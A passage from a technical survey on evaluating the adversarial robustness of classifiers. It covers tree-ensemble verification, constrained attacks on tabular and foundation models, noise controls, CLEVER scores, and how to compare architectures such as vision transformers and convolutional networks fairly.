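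For a single tree, the exact distance takes very little computation. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that the inputs reaching a given leaf form a box. Suppose an approved applicant has an income of 0.52 and a debt of 0.30, both scaled from 0 to 1. One of the tree's two rejecting leaves covers incomes up to 0.50 with debts above 0.20, and the other covers incomes above 0.50 with debts above 0.45. Reaching the first requires lowering income by 0.02, and reaching the second requires raising debt by 0.15. The minimum ℓ∞ distance is therefore 0.02.

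An ensemble is harder to check because its prediction depends on which leaf the row reaches in every tree. A combination of leaves is possible only if their boxes share a point, which they do whenever every pair of boxes overlaps. The number of combinations can still grow exponentially with the number of trees. For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues work out the possible combinations within small groups of trees and ignore most conflicts between groups. This allows some impossible combinations, so the result is a proven lower bound that may be below the true value.

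They compared this bound with exact distances from Kantchelian's method and with an attack that needs only the model's outputs. The figures below are average ℓ∞ distances over 500 rows for ordinary boosted ensembles, with features scaled to the range 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Proved lower bound | Exact distance | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
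| ijcnn1 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| webspam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |

On webspam, the attack overestimated the ensemble's robustness by a factor of about 36. The exact method took 47 seconds per row on this dataset, and the lower bound took 0.4 seconds. An FGSM accuracy gap would have been zero on all four datasets.

### Attacks that respect the constraints

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, define a valid table row by four kinds of constraint:

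- **Fixed features:** an applicant for a loan can't change values that the lender assigns.
- **Limits:** a feature has to stay between a lowest and a highest value.
- **Types:** a count must be a whole number, and a category must be one of the listed options.
- **Relationships:** a web address can't be shorter than the host name it contains.

The gradient attack CAPGD adapts its step size as APGD does and subtracts a penalty from the loss for every broken constraint. After each step, a repair operation recalculates any feature that other features determine, such as a total. The full attack, CAA, then runs the genetic algorithm MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. MOEVA keeps a population of altered rows, changes them at random, and favours those that are close to being misclassified, to the original row and to satisfying the constraints. It needs no gradients, so it also works on tree-based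 models.

An attack that produces an invalid row counts as a failure, so a poor attack can make a fragile model look robust. On a table of phishing and legitimate web addresses, an older constrained attack lowered the accuracy of TabTransformer, a transformer for tables, from 93.6% to 91.9%, whereas CAPGD lowered it to 10.9%.

Even CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks tested on CTU, a table of network traffic with 360 constraints. The full attack also includes a random search, which found weaknesses that the gradients had almost entirely missed. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark that uses the full attack, reports that the accuracy of one of these networks fell from 96.0% to 0.0% and that of another from 95.1% to 40.8%.

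*TabularBench* covers five tables, with 28 to 24,222 features. On the web-address table, five architectures had clean accuracy between 92.5% and 94.4%, but their accuracy under attack ranged from 8.9% to 58.0%. For networks with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the constraints showed no relation to robustness to attacks that respected them. An ordinary FGSM gap, which ignores the constraints, is therefore probably a poor guide to robustness on these tables.

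The benchmark attacks only rows from the class that matters most, such as phishing addresses, so a model that called every address phishing would score 100% both before and after the attack. This may explain an odd result on a table of intensive-care patients, where adversarial training raised one network's clean accuracy from 79.8% to 98.4%. Accuracy on patients who survived would show whether the network had begun to predict death for most patients.

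The attack budget is an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. If flags are 0 or 1, that is too small to flip a single flag or change a single category. On the malware table, which has 24,222 features, all the models kept at least 92% accuracy. Simonetto and colleagues describe them as completely robust, but a larger budget or a better attack could lower their accuracy.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is pretrained on a very large number of artificial tables. To classify a row in a new table, it uses labelled rows from that table as context and needs no further training. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, using the full constrained attack at the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The figures are the percentage of rows in the attacked class that each model classified correctly. STG is a network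 that learns which features to ignore.

| Model | Loans, clean | Loans, attacked | Web addresses, clean | Web addresses, attacked | Intensive care, clean | Intensive care, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 25.2 | 70.7 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 20.2 | 75.5 | 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 97.4 | 16.3 | 80.4 | 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 95.9 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 11.0 |
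| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 56.9 | 77.6 | 63.6 |

The foundation models were about as fragile as XGBoost. On the loan data, for example, the attack overturned 85% of TabPFNv2's correct predictions and 85% of XGBoost's. STG was much more robust on all three tables.

On web addresses, the gradient attack CAPGD left TabICL's accuracy at 82.9%, while the full attack reduced it to 20.2%, so using gradients alone would have greatly understated its vulnerability. Djilani and colleagues mark gradient attacks as not applicable to the two tree models, which is better than reporting a gap of zero.

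Testing a defence only with a gradient attack can make it look much stronger than it is. One defence left TabPFNv2's weights unchanged and replaced rows in its context with adversarial versions. When CAPGD, a gradient attack, generated those rows, accuracy on web addresses rose from 47.6% to 94.7% under CAPGD but only from 25.2% to 25.9% under the full attack. When the full attack generated the rows, accuracy under the full attack rose to 69.4%.

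The true robust accuracies are probably lower than the table shows, because the full attack used only 100 rounds of genetic search. Increasing the search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved both foundation models' accuracy on web addresses. An attacker also does not always need access to the model. Loan applications altered to fool VIME, an ordinary neural network, reduced TabICL's accuracy to 8.8%, slightly below the result of attacking TabICL directly.

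### Subtracting the effect of random noise

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, added a control that most studies leave out. To measure each attack's advantage over noise, they also changed the same rows at random, with the same limit on the change to any feature, and subtracted the share of answers this flipped from the share the attack flipped.

The experiments used two tables of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 with 75 features and N-BaIoT with 114. Three models had to separate harmless traffic from attacks, and all were more than 99% accurate on unchanged rows. In each of five trials, the models had 2,000 labelled rows to learn from or use as context and were tested on 1,000 rows.

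For each classifier, Nassiri and colleagues trained a substitute, a small neural network that imitated the classifier's output probabilities. They attacked the substitute with PGD and tested the altered rows on the original classifier. This method avoids using XGBoost's own gradients, which are zero. The substitutes agreed with the originals on about 98% to 99% of unchanged rows, but they may have agreed less on altered ones, so a direct attack could do more damage.

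The results below are in percentage points, with ε in standard deviations.

| Dataset | Model | Advantage over noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 at ε = 0.20 (its largest) |
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL | 35.1 at ε = 0.05, 0.6 at ε = 0.50 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 38.5 at ε = 0.30 (its largest) |
| N-BaIoT | TabPFN-2.5 | 54.3 at ε = 0.30 (its largest) |
| N-BaIoT | TabICL | 0.1 at ε = 0.05, 51.4 at ε = 0.50 |
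| N-BaIoT | XGBoost | 52.0 at ε = 0.10 (its largest), 38.6 at ε = 0.50 |

For XGBoost on N-BaIoT at ε = 0.50, the attack flipped 64.7% of the predictions, and random noise, used as a control, flipped 26.1%. Random changes alone could therefore cause a good part of the attack's errors. Without the control, a reader would attribute all of them to the attack's choice of direction.

The control matters more for tables than for images because random noise is much closer to the worst case when there are few features. In a linear model with n features, FGSM's advantage over random steps is a factor of √n, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image but only about 9 for a row with 75 features and about 2 for a row with five.

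Standardised units can also hide large changes. Suppose 99 network connections last one second and one lasts 1,000 seconds. The standard deviation is about 99 seconds, so an ε of 0.1 adds or removes about 10 seconds, ten times the length of a typical connection. Any classifier that relies on duration might change its prediction, whichever way the other features change.

A model can be fragile even when an attack has only a small advantage over noise. On CIC-IDS2017 at ε = 0.50, the attack's advantage against TabICL was only 0.6 points because noise caused misclassifications almost as often as the attack did. The model was fragile in nearly every direction, which is worse than being fragile in one. Evaluators should therefore report both rates and not rank models by the difference.

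The noise was also weaker than the shared limit suggests. Each feature's change was uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, so its average size was ε/2, whereas an ℓ∞ attack usually moves most features by nearly ε. Moving every feature by the full ε in a random direction would be a fairer control and probably reduce some of the advantages in the table.

He and colleagues also included random noise and reported a success rate as high as 65.9% for it. But their formula also counts rows that the model already got wrong as successes. Logistic regression was only 63.7% accurate on their Higgs table, so the success rate against it would be about 36% with no attack at all. Nassiri's rates avoid this problem because they cover only rows that the model got right before the attack.

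Neither study shows that an attacker could produce the altered rows. Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every feature independently, including statistics that a monitoring system calculates from the same packets. They describe the result as a weakness of the models rather than a practical attack on a network.

### Tables with few features

CLEVER's sampling is much more reliable when the data has few features. The earlier example had a margin of 5 − u − u²/10, where u is the distance moved in one direction, and its steepest slope in the ball of radius 5 is 2. With 3,072 features, the score was about 4.5, well above the true distance of 3.66. With five features, about one point in 860 has u above 4.5, where the slope is at least 1.9. The largest of 512,000 sampled slopes would be about 1.99, giving a score of about 2.5, almost exactly the radius that the Lipschitz bound guarantees.

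A table's column count can understate the number of features a model receives. One-hot encoding turns the Adult table's 14 columns into 105 features. But having few features doesn't guarantee a good estimate, since CLEVER's slope was 28.5% too high in Jordan and Dimakis's tests with ten features. The radius also needs care, because a ball with a radius of five standard deviations would contain most rows of a typical table, including many that have nothing in common with the original row.

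Small tables also make exact methods more practical. Chen and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of features, the time to verify a tree ensemble exactly grows only polynomially with its size. This result doesn't extend to neural networks, where verification time depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs. But networks for small tables are often small enough for an exact verifier to finish.

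A mixed-integer verifier can also handle the constraints. Kantchelian and colleagues use a single equation to require that exactly one column of a one-hot category be 1, and the same equation works in a mixed-integer program for a ReLU network. The verifier can then find the smallest valid change, while CLEVER can only estimate a bound over a ball that contains many invalid rows. On a small tabular network, CLEVER is worth computing mainly when the exact verifier runs out of time.

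## Comparing robustness across architectures

A claim that one architecture is more robust than another may refer to two trained networks or to two designs. For two trained networks, an evaluator can sometimes show that one is more robust on a given test set by proving a lower bound on its robust accuracy that exceeds the other's accuracy under attack.

A difference in robustness between two networks, such as a transformer and a convolutional network, is weak evidence about their architectures unless it recurs across training runs. Each network is only one sample of what training could produce, and training can matter more than architecture. The accuracy of Wong and colleagues' 18-layer residual network under PGD ranged from 0% to 50.69%, depending on how they made the training examples.

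### The 18-model study

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers, the largest comparison of this kind at the time. The classifiers came from seven families: AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet. Their accuracy ranged from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet.

For each model, they started from the same 1,000 validation images and dropped those it misclassified. They attacked the models with FGSM, iterative FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and EAD, which also penalises the ℓ1 size of the change to the image. They also computed ℓ2 CLEVER scores on 100 of the images, targeting a random class and the least likely class.

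When FGSM aimed at a randomly chosen class, it succeeded in under 3% of cases at every setting, and larger budgets lowered its success rate further. Used alone, it would have made all 18 models look robust. Iterative FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on nearly every image, so Su and colleagues compared the models by the size of the changes these attacks needed.

They then fitted lines to six models: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. If e is the share of images a model misclassifies, the lines for random targets are:

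- **ℓ∞ distance, iterative FGSM:** (6.2 + 2.9 ln e) × 10⁻²
- **ℓ2 distance, Carlini and Wagner:** (2.1 + 1.1 ln e) × 10⁻⁵
- **ℓ2 CLEVER score:** (12.5 + 4.6 ln e) × 10⁻⁶

The error e is below 1, so its logarithm is negative, and all three measures fall as accuracy rises. Halving the error lowers the ℓ∞ distance by about 0.02. The line gives a distance of 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet. Su and colleagues concluded that there is a clear trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

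The choice of the six models weakens this conclusion. They form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model beat any of them on both accuracy and robustness. A more accurate model on the frontier must have a lower robustness score, because otherwise it would beat a less accurate one on both counts and remove it from the frontier. The line was therefore certain to fall, and only its shape is a finding. MobileNet-0.50-160, which is not on the frontier, was slightly more accurate than AlexNet, at 59.1% against 56.9%, but among the most vulnerable models on every measure. The ℓ∞ line also reaches zero at an accuracy of 88%, so it can't hold for models much more accurate than these six.

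Another possible bias is that more accurate models were tested on harder images. NASNet's test set included many images that were left out of AlexNet's because AlexNet misclassified them, and these probably have smaller margins. Su and colleagues checked for this bias by repeating both attacks on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly, and the trend remained.

They also found that models in the same family had similar robustness despite differing in size, and concluded that architecture matters more than size. That may be right, but models in a family often share a training recipe and input size too, so the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of architecture.

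In the study's transfer tests across 306 pairs of models, most adversarial examples fooled only models from the family they were made on, though examples made on VGG models fooled other families much more often. Comparing architectures with a fixed set of examples would therefore make the models most like the source model look weakest.

### The effect of dividing by pixel count

The 18 models take input images of different sizes. A MobileNet's input is 128, 160 or 224 pixels wide, as shown by the last number in its name, while the standard NASNet's is 331 pixels wide. Su and colleagues therefore divided each ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels to make the comparison fair.

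Dividing an ℓ2 score by the number of input values, n, overcorrects for image size. Changing each of n values by c gives a change with ℓ2 size c√n, so dividing by √n recovers c. Dividing by n leaves c/√n, which shrinks as the image grows. If two networks tolerated the same change per pixel, the one with 331×331 images would look 1.48 times less robust than the one with 224×224 images.

Su and colleagues describe dividing by the number of input values only for attack distances, but they seem to have divided the CLEVER scores as well. Their line gives AlexNet a score of 0.0000086, whereas Weng and colleagues found average ℓ2 scores between 0.13 and 0.62 on three ImageNet networks. Dividing by the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image would account for the difference.

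The fitted lines give a rough estimate of how much this matters. The table shows how many times more robust AlexNet is than NASNet under each correction, assuming inputs 224 pixels wide for AlexNet and 331 for NASNet.

| Measure | Divided by n (as published) | Divided by √n | Not divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 attack distance | 6.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| ℓ2 CLEVER score | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| ℓ∞ attack distance | not applicable | not applicable | 3.4 |

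The ℓ∞ trend is unaffected, because the largest change to any one pixel needs no correction for size. The ℓ2 attack trend is weaker with the fairer correction but still large. The ℓ2 ratios are very rough, because the published coefficients have only two digits and NASNet is close to where the line reaches zero. Most of the CLEVER trend disappears, and without any division it slightly reverses. The CLEVER scores are therefore poor evidence that more accurate models are less robust.

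The division favours models with small inputs. MobileNet-0.50-160 did badly anyway, so its weakness isn't a product of the correction.

### When the measures disagree

The three ImageNet networks in the original CLEVER paper show how easily a ranking can change. These are average ℓ2 distances from Carlini and Wagner's attack and average ℓ2 CLEVER scores:

| Network | Random class: attack | Random class: CLEVER | Least likely: attack | Least likely: CLEVER | Runner-up: attack | Runner-up: CLEVER |
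|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.767 | 0.357 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.837 | 0.617 | 0.190 | 0.144 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.628 | 0.524 | 0.287 | 0.234 |

With random targets, the attack ranks ResNet-50 first and Inception-v3 last, while CLEVER gives the opposite order. For the other two target types, both measures rank the same network first but reverse the order of the other two. The attack's own ranking also changes with the target type, and each network comes first for one of the three.

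Neither random-target ranking is convincing. The attack distances differ by only 9% between first and last, over at most 100 images, so their order could be chance. The CLEVER scores differ by 56%, but the top-ranked network, Inception-v3, is also the one whose scores most often exceeded the attack distance. Even if every score were a true lower bound, the mean minimum adversarial distance would be between 0.299 and 0.647 for ResNet-50 and between 0.466 and 0.595 for Inception-v3. These ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust.

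Input size probably contributes to the reversal. Inception-v3 normally takes images 299 pixels wide, and MobileNet takes 224. After division by √n, MobileNet is ahead of Inception-v3 on both measures.

Reversals also occur when the architecture stays the same. *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (2022) tested four versions of a network that identifies devices from their hardware behaviour. Higher is better in every column, and the last column shows the average relative size of successful FGSM changes.

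| Version | Untargeted CLEVER | Targeted CLEVER | FGSM change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0056 | 0.0218 | 0.0616 |
| Defensive distillation | 0.0058 | 0.0239 | 0.0613 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0045 | 0.0210 | 0.0648 |
| Both defences | 0.0052 | 0.0240 | 0.0639 |

Adversarial training ranks first on the FGSM measure and last on both CLEVER scores. The network with both defences scores higher than the undefended network on targeted CLEVER but lower on untargeted CLEVER. This can happen because the untargeted score depends on the nearest rival class, and a defence can move one class further away while bringing another closer.

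*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such disagreements happen. It ranked groups of 7 to 14 image classifiers by their accuracy under 50-step PGD, then counted how many pairs were put in the same order by a measure that needs less computation. Guessing would get half the pairs right. CLEVER got 81% right using ten unlabelled pictures of faces or places, but 43% on large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. FGSM averaged 48% over all the tests.

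The poor FGSM result may be partly due to using too few images. If Wang and colleagues scored FGSM by accuracy on ten images, only 11 scores were possible, so some of the 14 models in the largest group had to tie, and the paper's formula counts ties as errors. FGSM might do much better on 1,000 labelled images. The CLEVER result is encouraging for rough sorting, but about one pair in five was still in the wrong order. The two strong attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, disagreed on only 3% of pairs in the group where Wang and colleagues compared them.

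### What differs besides the architecture

Two networks with different architectures usually differ in other ways too, and any of these can produce a difference in robustness.

The amount of training data, pretraining, augmentation (random changes to the training images), the optimiser and the number of passes through the data can all affect robustness. Two published networks with different names rarely share all of these.

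Differences in clean accuracy distort any comparison of two networks' FGSM gaps. Testing only on images that both networks classify correctly removes this problem, but it also excludes the images on which they differ most.

**Input size and preprocessing.** An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change more than twice as many values in a 331-pixel image as in a 224-pixel one. A fairer test would perturb the same input image for every network and treat resizing as part of the network, since the attack can compute gradients through that step. Su and colleagues found that resizing adversarial examples after generating them greatly weakened transferred attacks, so doing this is not equivalent.

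Wang and colleagues point out that raw gradient sizes are not comparable across architectures, partly because networks produce logits on different scales. These differences in scale don't affect CLEVER scores, but they do affect any test with a fixed logit threshold. When Su and colleagues required the target class's logit to exceed all others by 40, the attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, one of their most vulnerable models.

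ResNets normally use ReLU activations, while vision transformers normally use GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. A ReLU network's gradient jumps where two linear pieces meet, but a GELU network's gradient changes gradually, which may make it easier for PGD to follow. The choice of activation could therefore affect both the measured accuracy and the quality of the examples used in adversarial training. Comparing a standard ResNet with a standard vision transformer changes both the activation and the layer type, but using GELU in the ResNet would separate their effects.

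Gradient masking can make the same attack work better on one architecture than on another. Suppose networks A and B classify every clean image correctly and have true robust accuracies of 40% and 35%. If the attack finds 95% of A's failures but only 80% of B's, the measured accuracies are 43% for A and 48% for B, so B wrongly ranks as more robust.

An accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 inputs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 47% to 53%. CLEVER studies often use only 100 images. Some of the one-point differences between architectures in published tables are probably sampling error.

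### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Researchers dispute whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early claims that transformers were more robust often relied on comparing large transformers, pretrained on a great deal of data, with smaller convolutional networks. Such comparisons can't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of model size and training data.

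In 2021, Bai and colleagues compared two networks of similar size, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S, with matched training. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the convolutional network became as robust as the transformer against PGD, AutoAttack and an attack that alters patches of texture once it was trained with the transformer's optimiser and strong augmentation. *In Transformer We Trust?* makes the stronger claim that, with the same training, convolutional networks can match or outperform transformers under PGD.

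The transformer did keep an advantage on pictures that were unusual or accidentally distorted rather than deliberately attacked. Bai and colleagues attributed this advantage to self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of a picture. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from using "robust" for two different properties.

Later work has not shown a general advantage for either design. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2022 study that found no consistent lead for transformers after standard training, and a 2024 study in which a new regularisation method put them ahead of convolutional networks. The 2024 result may reflect the method more than the architecture, unless the convolutional networks were trained equally well. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a software toolkit, also found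 adversarially trained transformers ahead, but some of its trained models came from other projects, so their training may have differed.

Matching the training is hard because a recipe that suits one architecture may fail on another. Bai and colleagues found that transformers could collapse during adversarial training unless the augmentation strength increased gradually. Training both networks with the same recipe, if it was developed for convolutional networks, could therefore understate how robust the transformer can be.

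*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared architectures after tuning the settings separately for each combination of network, method and dataset. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small image datasets, using two forms of adversarial training and three fine-tuning schedules, which gave 1,440 combinations. Training used ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, and the tests used AutoAttack under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

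After the longest full fine-tuning, a convolutional network did best on all six datasets. A version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, with 80 to 90 million parameters ranked first overall. Two versions of CoAtNet, which combines convolution with attention, ranked second and third.

This ranking is strong evidence against a general advantage for transformers, but weaker evidence that convolution itself is more robust. It also counts clean accuracy and resistance to accidental distortions such as blur and snow. The networks had different pretraining, and the top-ranked one was pretrained on the large ImageNet-22k dataset. Each network also got the same amount of compute for tuning, so slower networks had fewer trials to find good settings.

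The order also depended on whether the networks were trained with ordinary adversarial training or with TRADES, which also penalises differences between a network's predictions on the original and altered images. Transformers did about equally well with either method, while convolutional and hybrid networks did better with TRADES. A study that used only ordinary adversarial training would therefore have underrated convolutional networks.

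The ranking also depended on the length of training. Networks whose pretraining had included adversarial examples ranked first, second and third after five passes over the data, but the best of them ranked ninth after 50.

In a smaller comparison, *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* tested four networks on CIFAR-10. The vision transformer's rank changed when only the measure changed. Lower values are better in every column.

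| Network | Gradient size | Success of Carlini and Wagner's attack (%) | Success of PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.11 | 14.29 | 55.95 |
| ViT-B-16 | 1.35 | 39.39 | 96.97 |
| ResNet18 | 1.99 | 22.97 | 89.19 |
| DenseNet121 | 2.93 | 54.55 | 94.81 |

The transformer ranks second by gradient size, third under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and last under PGD. The paper labels the gradient column CLEVER, but the values omit the margin, so they depend on the scale of each network's logits. The paper also sets the PGD results aside because training used a different attack. This seems like a mistake because a real attacker could use PGD, which succeeded on more images for every network.

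The paper gives a sample size of 500, but the attack rates fit much smaller totals. Both rates for the transformer match whole numbers of images out of 66, and both for DenseNet121 match whole numbers out of 77. If those were the totals, PGD failed on two images for the transformer and four for DenseNet121, which is far too few to rank the two models.

The same paper uses theoretical upper bounds on each architecture's sensitivity to predict that DenseNet121 is the least robust, followed by VGG16, ResNet18 and the transformer. In the experiment, VGG16 came first on every measure. The bounds are calculated by multiplying limits for each layer, and bounds of this kind are usually too loose to rank networks.

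### Trust scores

Some frameworks convert robustness measures into a grade that people without technical training can compare. In *A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models*, Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues grade tabular classifiers from 1 to 5 on fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability. By default, the overall trust score is the plain average of the four grades.

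The robustness grade doesn't use the FGSM accuracy gap, and it uses different measures for different models:

- **Neural networks:** the CLEVER score, the sensitivity of the loss to the input, and the average size of successful changes from FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool.
- **Logistic regression and support vector machines:** the same three attack measures, without CLEVER or loss sensitivity.
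- **Tree models:** the method of Chen and colleagues, which gives a proved lower bound or an exact distance.

Any model that outputs probabilities is also measured on how well it predicts. A grade of 4 for a tree may be based on a proof, while the same grade for a neural network is based partly on an estimate. Organisations can adjust the thresholds that convert each measure into a grade, so two organisations could give the same model different grades.

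The attack measures also have problems. The framework divides the ℓ2 size of each successful attack's change by the size of the original input and averages the results, leaving out failed attacks. If an attack succeeds on one row in 100 for model A and on every row for model B, with changes of the same relative size, both models get the same figure. If FGSM always uses its full budget, the size of its changes mostly depends on the chosen ε rather than the model.

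Dividing by the size of the input also makes the result depend on how the data are scaled. Suppose a column has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 10, and an attack must move a value of 1,010 by 5. The relative change is about 0.5% in the original units. After standardising, the value is 1 and the change is 0.5, or 50%, so the same attack looks about a hundred times harder.

This affects the framework's own example, which compares two support vector machines that detect attacks on small networked devices. The first used standardised data and got a robustness grade of 3.5, while the second used unscaled data and got 2.5. Huertas Celdran and colleagues conclude that the first is more robust, but scaling alone might explain the difference. The first also has the higher overall score, 3.1 against 2.5, partly because standardising the data and using a conventional train-test split raise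 the accountability grade.

Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. A model graded 1 on robustness and 5 on everything else has an overall score of 4.

*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes an approach from the French research programme Confiance.ai that doesn't give models an overall grade. Engineers first set the largest drop in performance they will accept at a given strength of disturbance. They then disturb the test data, measure the drop, and compare it with the limit. If the drop is slightly too large, they can reduce the disturbance until the model passes, to find how much disturbance it tolerates.

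This is easier to interpret than a grade because the result is for a specific disturbance and limit. But for deliberate attacks, a pass still depends on the attack's quality. The programme's attack tool uses PGD, DeepFool and NewtonFool from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Siedel and colleagues found that the toolbox's versions of DeepFool and NewtonFool often made larger changes than necessary.

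### A comparison protocol

A fair comparison of two architectures could follow these steps:

1. **State the claim.** Name the dataset, the sizes of the networks and the changes an attacker can make. "More robust on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255" is testable, but "more robust" is not.
2. **Match the training.** Use the same data, pretraining and number of passes. Try several recipes on both architectures, with the same number of tuning trials for each, and report every result as well as the best. Tune on separate images from those in the final test.
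3. **Train several networks of each design.** Five runs with different random seeds would show how much robustness varies when the architecture stays the same.
4. **Attack the same images.** Apply the change to a common picture before any resizing or rescaling, and report clean accuracy over the whole test set.
5. **Use several budgets and norms.** Plot robust accuracy against the budget for each norm. If the curves cross, neither architecture is more robust at every budget.
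6. **Use strong attacks.** Run AutoAttack on every network, add an attack designed for each architecture, and count an image as broken if any attempt succeeds. Check each architecture separately for gradient masking. Don't rank the networks by FGSM.
7. **Prove what is feasible.** On small networks, run a verifier and report timeouts. If A's certified accuracy is higher than B's accuracy under attack, A is more robust on those images. CLEVER scores can't replace the certified figure, although a large disagreement between them and the attack distances is a reason to investigate.
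8. **Use a paired test.** Both networks face the same images, so compare them image by image.

The last step can make a large difference. Suppose A withstands every attack on 520 of 1,000 images and B on 490. If the two results came from separate sets of images, the difference of 30 would be only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose both networks are tested on the same images, and both withstand the attacks on 470 of them. A alone withstands them on 50 and B alone on 20. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only these 70 images, because the other 930 don't distinguish the networks. If neither network were better, each of the 70 would be equally likely to favour A or B, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

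Even this result applies only to two trained networks under a particular set of attacks. To support a claim about architectures, the evaluator should repeat the comparison with the networks from step 3 and check that the difference between the designs is large compared with the variation between training runs.
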